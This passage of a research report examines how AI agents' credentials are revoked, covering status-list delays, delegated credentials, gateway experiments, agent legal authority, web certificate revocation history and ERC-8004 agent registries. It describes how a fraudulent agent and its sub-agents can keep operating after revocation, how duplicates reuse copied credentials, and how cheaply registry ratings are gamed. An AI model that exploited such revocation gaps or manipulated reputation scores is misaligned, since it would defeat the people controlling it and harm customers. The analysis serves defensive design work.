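In the worst case, the company decides at 1 p.m., just after publishing a list, so the next list appears at 2 p.m. A booking site that downloaded the old list just before 2 p.m. keeps using it until 2:15. A site that checks every time therefore refuses Pomelo within 40 + 20 + 60 + 15 = 135 minutes of the first fraudulent sale. If the timing is random, the average delay is about 98 minutes, because the waits for publication and for the saved copy to expire average half as long.

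If a site checks only expiry dates and never the list, it may accept a revoked credential until it expires. If the company renewed Pomelo's credential for 24 hours just before deciding to revoke it, the site may accept it until 1 p.m. the next day, about 25 hours after the fraud began. A site that checked the list only once, when Pomelo opened an account, is in nearly the same position. If Pomelo takes $4,000 a day, it would take $375 in 135 minutes and about $4,170 in 25 hours.

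| Arrangement | Longest time from first fraud to refusal |
|---|---|
| Hourly list, kept for 15 minutes | 135 minutes |
| New list at the moment of decision, kept for 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| No list, one-hour credentials | 120 minutes |
| No list, 24-hour credentials | 25 hours |

One-hour credentials cut off a misbehaving agent slightly sooner than the hourly list does, but each agent must renew its credentials 24 times a day. Publishing the new list immediately is faster still, and brings the total to 75 minutes. Detection and decision take 60 of those minutes, which better cryptography won't shorten. Automatically suspending the agent on the first credible report would remove the 20 minutes for deciding and bring the total to 55.

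All these figures apply only if the signer wants to revoke. Pomelo signs its sub-agents' credentials and can renew them daily, indefinitely.

### Powers that agents pass on

A delegation chain forms when an agent gives part of its authority to a helper, which may pass a smaller part to another helper. For example, the payment company might let Pomelo charge customers' cards. Pomelo passes this power to its payments sub-agent, which lets a refund helper return amounts below 50 dollars.

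A central server can issue the helper's narrower credential. Each agent in the chain asks the server for a reduced version to pass on, and the server can refuse once somebody has revoked the original. South notes that this simplifies revocation but adds a delay, since each delegation needs a call to the server.

Some newer credentials, such as macaroons, avoid the call. The sub-agent adds the text "refunds below 50 dollars" to its macaroon, then runs that text and the macaroon's authentication code through a one-way function to produce a new code. It gives the refund helper the restricted macaroon with the new code in place of the old one. The helper can add further restrictions but can't remove any, because it can't recover the old code from the new one. A service that knows the original secret can verify the whole chain by repeating the calculation.

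This convenience makes revocation difficult. The payment company never sees the narrower credentials, so it doesn't know how many exist or who has them. If it cancels the original, any service that checks the original's status will also refuse every credential derived from it, including those of helpers that did nothing wrong. To recall only the refund helper's powers, the company would need an identifier for a credential it has never seen. A service that works offline will still accept the original and everything derived from it until they expire. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, with no clear way to pass a user's decision promptly down a chain of offline credentials.

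The remedies South describes rely on messages. Under the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, organisations notify one another of security events almost immediately. A related protocol lets an identity provider order a website to end a user's session. Both are promising inside a company or among partners, where an identity provider knows which services to notify. Pomelo has no identity provider. Its helper can also present its credential to a service that nobody upstream knows about, and South doesn't explain how a revocation notice would reach that service.

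Since nobody can guarantee prompt revocation everywhere, South also recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A time limit does little to restrain a fast program, which can make 36,000 calls on a one-hour credential at ten calls a second. A limit of 50 calls holds however late the revocation arrives, but someone has to keep the count. If ten services each count separately and don't compare totals, the agent can make 500 calls.

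A delegated credential can also outlast the one it came from. Suppose Pomelo's credential expires 25 hours after the fraud began, and a minute before that Pomelo signs a new 24-hour credential for its sub-agent. A booking site that checks only whether Pomelo's credential was valid when it signed will accept the sub-agent until about hour 49. The scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* prevents this by keeping every delegated credential within the limits of its parent, so the sub-agent's would expire with Pomelo's.

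*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that delegations between agents can branch and merge. For example, Pomelo's payments sub-agent might also work for an honest travel agency. Revoking the authority it received from Pomelo would leave the agency's grant in place, which is right if the sub-agent merely followed orders but wrong if it took part in the fraud.

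An agent may also duplicate itself outside the agreed rules. The duplicate receives no credential of its own, so *Law at the Speed of AI* expects participating services to turn it away. But if it has a copy of the original's credential, a service will accept it until the service receives notice of the revocation. Keeping the key in a chip that can't export it prevents this copying, but Pomelo's operator chooses Pomelo's hardware and could choose hardware without such a chip.

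### Calls that go through after a revocation

Large services usually check credentials at several gateways, which are programs that stand between agents and the tools they call. Each gateway remembers for a while what an agent may do. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines how a revocation can seem to succeed while some gateways still let the agent through. It divides a revocation's progress into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message about it, and gets an acknowledgement from a receiving server. That server stores the message, every gateway installs the block, and finally no forbidden action takes effect.

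Their main experiment used 16 rented machines, with eight gateways and two receiving servers, each serving four gateways. A program made 225 calls that would each write a file or a database record. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 after the revocation. The researchers then cut the link between one receiving server and its four gateways, and left everything else running. That server still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared successful to the issuer. But its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in all 30 rounds on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call.

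The 112 out of 225 reflects how the researchers divided the calls, not how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment showed that an issuer can't tell a complete revocation from a half-complete one using acknowledgements and stored messages, because these were identical in both cases.

Liu and colleagues also revoked a live agent's authority mid-task. The agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The revocation came after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result. With working gateways, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the link cut, it made 344 further calls, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed files or records. Part of the difference arose because an agent tends to give up when its calls are refused and continue when they succeed. Only 4 of 60 runs passed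 the benchmark's own test of success, but an agent that fails its tasks can still overwrite files while its permissions are live.

Revocation also doesn't undo calls that have already finished. If Pomelo charges a card at 12:59 p.m. and the payment company revokes its powers at 1 p.m., the charge stands until somebody refunds it. A charge waiting in an overnight batch may also go through, unless the payment system has something like Zhu and Wang's fence to reject it.

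Liu and colleagues check whether a revocation has worked by listing the gateways in advance, collecting a receipt from each, and separately watching the affected files and accounts for a set period. They tested this method on eight cases, in only one of which the revocation had worked. Treating a revocation as complete once the message was stored gave seven false successes, relying on the gateways' receipts gave five, and the full method gave none. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software does what they intended.

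An outsider can run a smaller test. The payment company could issue a dummy credential, revoke it, wait 75 minutes, and present it to a booking site. If the site accepts it, the site either isn't checking for revocation or is using an old list. A refusal is weaker evidence, since another of the site's gateways might have accepted it.

### Whether revocation needs a central provider

Reid and colleagues are partly right to argue that reliably announcing a credential's withdrawal requires a central provider that stays in contact with everyone who might check the credential.

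Publishing a withdrawal doesn't require such a provider. The payment company doesn't need to know which booking sites have dealt with Pomelo, because each site finds the status list's address in the credential. If withdrawals are published on a ledger, no single company has to host them. Xu and colleagues registered a DID on an Ethereum test network in about 15 seconds and estimated that it would cost less than a dollar on the main network. Deactivating one should take about as long and cost about as much.

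Getting everyone to read the revocation is harder, and a central provider helps less with this than Reid and colleagues imply. In the gateway experiment, half the gateways still let the agent through, even though one identity server issued every revocation and knew both receiving servers. Liu and colleagues observe that no protocol can get new information to an unreachable gateway. A central provider's advantage is that it can know which gateways should reply and follow up with those that haven't. The payment company can't do this for Pomelo's credential, partly because the status list is designed to keep the company from learning who checks it. This protects the privacy of honest agents but makes it harder to confirm that a revocation has been read.

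Sending revocation notices by several independent routes helps. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 gateways, an operator withheld updates at a rate of 20 percent. Gateways that received direct messages, backed by an independent repair route, let through about 0.9 forbidden calls each, compared with about 51 for gateways that only polled a shared log. When the rate rose to 50 percent, the combination still let through fewer than two per gateway, but it exceeded the researchers' preset message limit.

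A relying party can also protect itself without waiting for anyone's message, by refusing any credential for which it lacks a recent status list. Pomelo then gains nothing from a lost or blocked update, because the relying party refuses its credential. But honest agents are refused too whenever the list is unavailable, and an attacker who takes the list offline can stop all of them at once. The rule may be too strict for a booking worth 200 dollars, but it seems reasonable for a transfer of 50,000.

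Reid and colleagues are right that nobody can guarantee that a revocation will reach every relying party, but relying parties can limit how long they are exposed by insisting on fresh information. This works only if the credential's signer is willing to revoke it. If Pomelo has a did:key, there is no valid deactivation to broadcast, with or without a central provider.

### When an agent's authority ends in law

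An operator can remain legally bound by an agent's actions after revoking its authority. Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to order linen and revokes its authority at 1 p.m. At 1:30 the agent orders $8,000 of towels from a regular supplier that hasn't heard about the revocation. The agent no longer has actual authority, which is the permission the chain gave it, but it may still have apparent authority, which comes from what the chain led the supplier to believe. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, under the common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to a third party that deals with it in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

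The paper cites an English case from 1879, *Drew v Nunn*. The defendant had presented another person to a trader as having authority to act for him, and then became insane, which ended that authority. The trader didn't know this and kept dealing with the agent, and the court made the defendant pay. A court would have to apply the principle to software by analogy, because a program isn't a legal person, but it might not find this very difficult. In a 2024 Canadian case that the paper also cites, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost.

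Third parties therefore need notice, and the chain has a financial reason to give it. On the timetable used for Pomelo, up to 75 minutes can pass between the decision to revoke and the last relying party's refusal, and someone has to bear the losses from that interval. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the parties agree beforehand who will bear them. Their contract could require the supplier to check the agent's authority before each order, and could count a revocation as notice once it is recorded. The supplier would then find it hard to argue that it reasonably relied on a credential that failed the check. The system would also log when the agent's legal authority ended and when the agent stopped, so that a court could see which orders fell in between. For parties without such a contract, whether an entry on a public list counts as notice depends on legislation.

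When cutting an agent off completely would do serious damage, the paper proposes narrowing its authority instead. The hotel chain might let its agent keep ordering up to $500 of soap a day while somebody finds a replacement.

Pomelo's case is different because its operator hasn't revoked anything. The payment company has withdrawn its own endorsement, which doesn't affect any authority the operator gave Pomelo. If a court treats Pomelo as acting for the operator, the operator is still responsible for rooms Pomelo sells after every booking site has refused its credentials.

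## What web certificates show about revocation at scale

Websites identify themselves with certificates, credentials that an outside organisation signs and can revoke. Hundreds of millions are in use, so the web is the largest test so far of whether a revoked credential stops working. For many years, browsers often accepted certificates even after issuers had published their revocation. Firefox largely fixed this for its own users in 2025, but its solution relies on public records and a degree of central control that agents don't have.

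### How a website gets a certificate

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. To get one for pomelo.example, Pomelo's operator generates a key pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, typically by asking them to put a random value on the website or in the domain's DNS records (its entries in the internet's directory of names). The authority then signs a certificate that includes a serial number and an expiry date.

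When a customer visits, Pomelo's server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser follows a chain of signatures up to a root certificate that came with the browser or operating system. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) used Apple's list of root certificates, which then had 222 entries. They point out that any authority can issue a certificate for any domain, so if one authority revoked Pomelo's certificate, Pomelo could ask another for a new one.

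A web certificate confirms that its holder controls a domain name, not that the holder is honest. Certificate authorities may revoke certificates that customers use for fraud, but the best-documented revocations concern leaked keys and issuers' mistakes. These cases are much better evidence of how well revocations spread than of whether anyone would decide to revoke a dishonest holder's certificate.

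The authority revokes a certificate by adding its serial number to a signed list, which serves the same purpose as the status lists for agents' credentials. A browser can download the whole list or query the authority's server about a single certificate in real time, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

### Heartbleed and the browsers that did not check

Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that many web servers used, became public on 7 April 2014. An attacker could send a one-byte message, claim it was about 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include the private key. OpenSSL didn't log these messages, so server owners couldn't tell whether an attacker had copied their keys. Every affected owner needed to update the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

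Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, measured how many exposed certificates owners replaced and revoked after the Heartbleed flaw was announced. They collected certificates for the million most popular domains from roughly weekly scans of the internet, then worked out which servers had run the faulty software, including those since repaired. They found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced about 27 percent of them and revoked fewer than 13 percent.

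Replacing a certificate without revoking it does little to stop a thief, who can use the old one until it expires. Owners failed to revoke 60 percent of the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed, and some of those were valid until 2020. About 4 percent of the replacements used the same key as before, so a stolen key would still work. Revocations also dropped every weekend. People caused the delays, not the authorities' publishing schedules, since 95 percent of authorities had signed a new revocation list within the previous day.

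Revocation was also expensive for issuers. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites an estimate from the internet company Cloudflare that Heartbleed added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill because its revocation list had grown so much.

Many browsers would have ignored the revocations anyway. Liu, Tome and colleagues built 244 test cases, using certificates that they had revoked or whose status was unavailable, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser handled every case correctly with its default settings. Internet Explorer made the most checks. Firefox made live queries but never checked the published lists, and Chrome mostly checked only certificates whose owners had passed stricter identity verification. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Android browsers asked websites to attach a signed status response but accepted the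 certificate even when the response marked it as revoked.

Google also sent Chrome a short list of revocations it had selected. Liu, Tome and colleagues found 41,105 of the 11.5 million known revocations on it, or 0.35 percent. They write that website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked. Booking sites and credential issuers could easily end up in the same position.

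### Why browsers accept a certificate when nobody answers

If the status server doesn't answer, the browser can refuse the certificate ("hard-fail") or accept it ("soft-fail"). Most browsers accept it. A hard-fail browser would turn honest parties away whenever the server was down, as would a booking site that insists on a recent status list. Users would probably blame the browser.

In *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), Korzhitskii and Carlsson queried the status of revoked certificates for 100 days, and about 0.22 percent of their requests to authorities other than Let's Encrypt timed out. If a browser made 100 checks a day with that failure rate and refused to connect whenever a check went unanswered, it would wrongly block a site about once every four or five days.

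But soft-fail makes the check nearly useless against the attacker it is meant to stop. To use a stolen key, an attacker usually has to get between the victim and the real website, for instance by running a café's wireless network. The attacker can then block the status query too. These queries are easy to pick out because browsers usually send them unencrypted (APNIC, *Revocation of X.509 certificates*, 2026).

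Live queries also reveal to the authority which site somebody is visiting, and they delayed Firefox connections by a median of 100 milliseconds, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Stapling avoids both problems, but in 2015 only 3 percent of certificates came from servers that supported it.

Liu, Tome and colleagues wanted browsers to refuse certificates whose revocation status was unknown, partly because angry customers would push certificate authorities to run more reliable servers. That might have worked if every browser had switched on the same day, but a browser that switched alone would probably have lost users before the servers improved.

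### Let's Encrypt: three million certificates and five days

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, had to attempt a mass revocation in March 2020 because of a bug. Domain owners can publish a CAA record, which lists the authorities that may issue certificates for their domains. Let's Encrypt sometimes had to check these records a second time before issuing a certificate. When ten names in a request needed rechecking, its software checked one of them ten times and skipped the other nine.

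According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), staff stopped issuing certificates two minutes after confirming the bug and installed a fix about two hours later. The bug potentially affected about 3 million certificates, 2.6 percent of those active. Nearly all were harmless, but the industry's rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them within five days.

Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption from the revocation deadline. In the public incident thread, *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (2020), a Mozilla representative replied that Mozilla grants no exceptions, but that each certificate authority must decide whether revoking would do more harm than missing the deadline. Let's Encrypt could therefore miss the deadline if it was willing to explain why and have an auditor record the breach.

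By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56 percent, most of which their owners had already replaced. It also prioritized revoking 445 certificates for domains whose records forbade it to issue them. It left 1,336,893 valid, and its scans found that 65 percent of those were still in use.

Let's Encrypt explained that the top search result for Firefox's revocation error gave instructions for turning off the check. Its staff expected many visitors to follow them and never turn the check back on. Revoking a million mostly harmless certificates could therefore have left people less protected against dangerous ones later.

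Staff then scanned the web twice a week and revoked certificates once owners had replaced them. The number outstanding fell to 685,234 on 27 March and 124,940 on 4 May, and reached zero on 29 May, 85 days after the deadline. Much of the decline came from certificates expiring, since Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted only 90 days. Korzhitskii and Carlsson found 297,242 affected certificates that expired during their one-month study without being revoked.

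Leaving the certificates valid was probably the right decision, because the bug had created little danger. That decision would have been much harder to defend if a few thousand of the million had belonged to criminals and nobody knew which ones.

### DigiCert: a missing underscore and a court order

DigiCert, a large commercial authority, had even less time in July 2024. One way its customers could prove control of a domain was to create a DNS record whose name began with an underscore and a random value. The underscore kept the name from matching a real web address. *DigiCert Revocation Incident* (DigiCert, 2024) explains that a software redesign begun in 2019 had omitted the underscore in some cases. The random value was so long that a match was practically impossible, but the rules treated the check as invalid and gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates.

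DigiCert warned its customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July and said it could not allow extensions. One customer, Alegeus, which runs benefits portals for American employers, sued for breach of contract and asked a Utah court for a temporary restraining order. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, records that the court granted the order at 18:50 UTC the next day, less than four hours before the deadline.

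A court can issue such an order without hearing the other side. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025), a presentation for the body where certificate authorities and browser makers set their rules, lists what the applicant must show: likely irreparable harm, a likely win at trial, a balance of hardship in its favour, and a benefit to the public. A business whose customers are about to lose access to their health benefits can make a decent case. Pomelo's operator could seek the same kind of order against the payment company, but would have to appear in court, which is a deterrent for someone in hiding.

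The court order covered only Alegeus, but an hour later DigiCert postponed revocation for everyone, to 3 August. It did so partly because of the order and partly because of discussions about critical infrastructure that it had held with customers and browser makers for much of the previous night. In the same thread, Chrome's representatives wrote that they had no authority to grant an exception and had not demanded any particular course of action. They added that this delay alone was not a reason to punish DigiCert.

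DigiCert first planned to give extra time only to customers with exceptional circumstances. It had not kept track of which customers those were, and when it asked, claims arrived faster than staff could review them. It stopped sorting the claims and gave nearly everyone extra time. By the evening of 3 August, five days after the warning, it had revoked all 83,267 website certificates.

Rowley blames the slowness of replacing certificates by hand. Many customers didn't see the warning in time, and some thought the email was a phishing attempt. As a remedy, DigiCert proposed ARI, a protocol that lets a certificate authority tell a customer's software to renew early. Let's Encrypt had called for something similar after its own incident. DigiCert initially gave the due date in its report as 2038, then corrected it to December 2024 after a reader noticed.

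One commenter argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and notified customers afterwards, so that nobody had time to sue. That is good advice for a stolen key or a fraudulent agent, but the 83,000 certificates in this case were almost certainly harmless, and revoking them without notice would have broken many working services to remove a negligible risk.

### Lists that come with the browser

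Browser makers can avoid live queries by sending revocations to every browser in advance. But the certificate authorities' roughly 3,000 lists total 300 megabytes, according to Mozilla, which is far too much for each browser to download every day.

CRLite, which Mozilla turned on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 in 2025, compresses this information. Mozilla's servers collect known certificates from public logs, where authorities record what they issue, and find out which ones the authorities have revoked. In November 2024 there were about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. Storing one bit for each would take about 114 megabytes. Schanck's data structure, the clubcard, uses two filters instead:

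1. The first filter matches every revoked certificate, but also matches about 1 in 64 valid ones by accident. It needs 6 bits per revoked certificate, or 48 million bits.
2. The accidental matches come to about 14 million. Mozilla knows which they are, because it has the full set. The second filter uses one bit for each of the 22 million matching certificates to separate the revoked from the valid.

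The total is

`8 × 6 + 8 + 900/64 ≈ 70 million bits`

or just under 9 megabytes, before a small overhead. Schanck gets this down to 6.7 megabytes by grouping certificates by issuer. Some authorities revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others, so a filter designed for each group wastes less space.

Firefox downloads about 300 kilobytes of revocation data a day and updates it every 12 hours. It looks up each certificate on the user's computer, so no authority learns which sites the user visits. An attacker on the user's network can't remove a revocation the browser has already downloaded. As Mozilla introduced the system, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

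In Schanck's tests, the filters had information about 93 percent of the certificates that users encountered. By Mozilla's count, Chrome's list still covered only about 1 percent of revocations (35,000 of 4 million). Mozilla is a competitor, but its figure fits with what Liu, Tome and colleagues found a decade earlier. Google tries to select the revocations that matter, but Mozilla argues that this can't be done reliably because about half of all revocations come with no stated reason.

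Live checks are disappearing. Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion certificate status requests a month at the start of 2025, and shut the service down that August. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking*, suggests that the approaching shutdown may have pushed Mozilla to finish CRLite. Firefox 142 stopped making live queries for ordinary certificates, and Mozilla has since prepared CRLite for Firefox on Android.

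Chrome, the most widely used browser, hasn't made live revocation checks since 2012, and APNIC found no change in April 2026. Chrome will therefore usually accept an ordinary revoked certificate until it expires, unless Google has put it on its short list of revoked certificates. Firefox will usually refuse such a certificate within a day or so of the authority publishing the revocation.

### Letting certificates expire sooner

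Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen key even in browsers that never check for revocation. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and is due to fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random time, the certificate has half its lifetime left on average, so cutting the maximum from 398 days to 47 reduces the average exposure from 199 days to about 24. Adam Langley, quoted by APNIC, argued that if certificates lasted only days, revocation "would take care of itself". The industry's rules already exempt the shortest-lived certificates from mandatory revocation.

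An owner who must renew certificates every few weeks will almost certainly automate the job, which should also make mass replacement easier. But some DigiCert customers with automated systems still couldn't meet the 24-hour deadline.

Expiry works against a thief because the thief can't renew the certificate without also controlling the domain. Pomelo controls its own domain, so its software could renew every 47 days for as long as the operator kept paying for the name, and no authority would check whether the hotel rooms existed. When an agent misbehaves under its own name, a short lifetime helps only if the issuer decides not to renew.

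Evidence that a certificate was revoked often disappears after the certificate expires. Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that Let's Encrypt's servers stopped reporting certificates as revoked within three days of expiry, and that other authorities' servers changed the status of 589 certificates from "revoked" to "good". This matters little for browsers, which refuse expired certificates anyway. But a hotel considering a new agent might want to know that three payment companies had revoked the agent's credentials last year.

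### Removing an issuer

When an authority itself is at fault, browser makers can remove it from their lists of trusted roots. In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to create hundreds of false certificates. One was for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar for its websites and had to find replacements quickly.

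Entrust's removal in 2024 was slower and involved no break-in. Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing "a pattern of compliance failures" and broken promises to improve. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out that many of those failures were late revocations, and that the announcement came about a month before DigiCert's incident. DigiCert therefore had an obvious reason to take its deadline seriously.

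Chrome kept accepting certificates that Entrust had issued before a cut-off date in November 2024, so existing customers could move to another authority as their certificates expired. The public logs made the cut-off practical, because they show when a certificate existed and make backdating difficult.

Large issuers are harder to remove. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls this the "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem. Let's Encrypt had issued 76 percent of the 49 million certificates in Korzhitskii and Carlsson's sample, and a browser that rejected all of them would seem broken to its users. If one company vouched for most agents, booking sites would be just as reluctant to drop it, even if it had vouched for many misbehaving agents like Pomelo.

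### Who would do the browser makers' job for agents

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make the browsers that nearly everyone uses, so they control the software that checks certificates, even though they don't run the issuers or the websites. Each can change which issuers its browser trusts, and send it a list of revoked certificates, without any action by website owners or users. Issuers follow the revocation rules largely because it would ruin them if Chrome stopped trusting their certificates.

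No company has the position with agents that browser makers have with web certificates. Each booking site chooses its own software and which issuers to trust. If 90 of 100 sites stop accepting a careless issuer, Pomelo can keep trading on the other 10. Reid and colleagues expect controls in open environments to depend on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action, all of which are slower than a browser update.

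A few companies might still gain similar influence. If most booking sites used the same two or three programs to check credentials, their makers could build in a list of acceptable issuers and regular revocation updates. Payment networks could require their merchants to use one of these programs. Concentration can develop even in systems that nobody meant to centralise. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that one content delivery company, Akamai, served 62 percent of responses to live certificate checks. The paper proposes publishing revocations through the domain name system to avoid this dependence.

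Copying CRLite would be difficult without a public log of agents' credentials. The second filter can correct the first one's accidental matches only because Mozilla knows which valid certificates cause them. With the filters described above, a valid credential missing from the log would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the first filter and then roughly a 1 in 2 chance of matching the second, so the software would wrongly reject about 1 in 128 such credentials. Firefox avoids these errors by first checking whether the filters cover a certificate. A booking site could do the same, but it would get no answer about unlogged credentials and would again have to choose between hard-fail and soft-fail.

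Refusing credentials of unknown status should be easier for agents than for browsers. A booking program that can't confirm a credential's status can wait a minute and try again, whereas a person looking at a blank page gives up. People also tire of warnings and look up how to turn them off, which a program won't do, although its owner might if sales fall. The case Liu, Tome and colleagues made for refusing these credentials is therefore stronger for agents than it was for the web.

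A website can sign its own certificate, much as an agent can generate its own DID, but browsers warn visitors because no approved authority has vouched for it. Since refusal is the default, withdrawing approval has an effect. If a booking site accepts any agent with a valid signature, issuers have no approval to withdraw. If it accepted only agents endorsed by issuers on a short list, it could refuse Pomelo soon after an endorsement ended, but the companies that kept the list would then decide which agents could do business at all.

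## Blocklisting an agent and keeping it from returning under a new name

A booking site can refuse Pomelo without waiting for an issuer to act. It adds Pomelo's DID to a blocklist, a list of identities it won't deal with, and can share that list with other sites. A registry can also delist Pomelo. But both steps apply to only one name, so they achieve very little if Pomelo can easily get a new one.

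### What each registry lets people remove

Suppose Pomelo's entry is in a registry that follows ERC-8004, a standard that came into use on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each blockchain that adopts the standard normally has one Identity Registry, a program on the blockchain that gives every agent a number and a token. Whoever holds the token controls the agent's entry, including the link to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its web addresses. A separate Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients.

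The first draft of the standard, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (*ERC-8004*, 2025), called the identifier "censorship-resistant". A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, states that nobody can delete the links and hashes stored on the blockchain. Pomelo's operator can change its link, but a cheated customer has no way under the standard to remove the entry.

If the registration file is on an ordinary web server, the hosting company can take it down, and the entry's link then stops working. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 percent of agents on BNB Smart Chain had put the whole file inside the link, and therefore on the blockchain, where a hosting company can't remove it.

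The entries are less permanent than the drafts suggest, because the deployed registry is upgradeable. It has a fixed part, which keeps the address and the data, and a replaceable part, which contains the rules. Mantlescan, a site for inspecting the Mantle blockchain, shows the same kind of fixed part in the registry there. According to *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, a guide to the contracts, only the contract's owner can authorise new rules. The owner could install rules that delete Pomelo's entry or let a committee suspend agents.

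The owner is a blockchain address that anyone can look up, though it needn't reveal who holds its keys. The guide advises owners to require several people's signatures or a waiting period for upgrades, and to consider handing control to a governance body. Ownership can also differ between blockchains. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contracts for the Filecoin blockchain, has its own owner address. The OpenZeppelin code on which the registry is built also lets an owner permanently give up the power to upgrade.

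In *ERC-8004 in production* (2026), a developer who signs as Tiago objects that a single owner controls agent identity for an entire blockchain, so one stolen key could affect every agent there. The objection is fair, but the owner's power is also the closest thing ERC-8004 has to a way of stopping an agent in an emergency. It is a clumsy method, because removing one fraudulent hotel agent would mean changing the program that every other agent relies on. Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026), a draft of the same standard for another blockchain, includes a function for revoking an agent and a field for its status.

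Most people will look for agents through a search service, not on the blockchain itself, and a search service can hide any agent. Tiago's own design gives each collection of agents a separate registry. The website that lists these registries can drop a bad collection, although its agents remain valid on the blockchain. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* lists agents and scores them by its own formula. For one agent on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, QuickNode discarded all four ratings because their labels weren't on its approved list or their values were out of range. The agent still scored 41 out of 100 because it got full marks for reliability and for resistance to fake reviewers.

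To delist Pomelo, its victims would therefore have to persuade each search service separately. They could check the result by searching every service for Pomelo's name, number and wallet. But the underlying data is public, so anyone can start another service that lists Pomelo again.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes an index called NANDA whose entries expire unless renewed. Each entry points to a signed file of facts about the agent, whose credentials may last less than five minutes. An issuer can also revoke a credential through a status list. The index links many outside registries, including agent stores run by companies. A company can drop an agent from its store, but the agent's operator can then try another store or register with the index directly.

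Raskar and colleagues aim to revoke an agent in under a second, but a site that checks only expiry dates could keep accepting a revoked agent for almost five minutes. Removing Pomelo from the index also wouldn't interrupt a sale already in progress, because agents need the index only to make contact and then communicate directly until their session expires.

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) gives a central body more control. Registrar nodes accept agents, a Root platform verifies and publishes their entries, and discovery nodes copy the entries so that others can search them. An entry can be suspended or revoked, and can be restored. The Root platform also authorises the registrars, which gives it leverage over one that admits fraudsters. This would probably work well against Pomelo inside the network, but it works by bringing back a central authority, and Pomelo's operator could register somewhere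 else. Coordination between several Root platforms is still unfinished.

### What 173,473 registrations contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch of ERC-8004 to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
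| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no link to a registration file. The abstract describes the agents in the table's second row as having a "live" service, but the study checked only whether the file declared a service, not whether the service responded. The share of working agents could be lower than the table shows.

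A few wallets registered many agents. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created nearly half of all entries, and one of them created 182. Bulk registration isn't always suspicious. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A blocklist that banned every identity from that account would ban thousands of unconnected owners.

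The ratings are a poor basis for a blocklist because a single one can ruin an agent. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer enter almost any number, and its built-in summary takes a plain average. To move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker submits one rating of

`(n + 1)t − nm`

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

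Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop that trick but not the manipulation. The number of perfect ratings an attacker needs to lift the average to *t* is

`n(t − m) / (100 − t)`

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80, for example, needs four more of 100 to reach 90. Because most agents have so few ratings, the median agent needed just one. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents, which is 259 times the cost of that rating.

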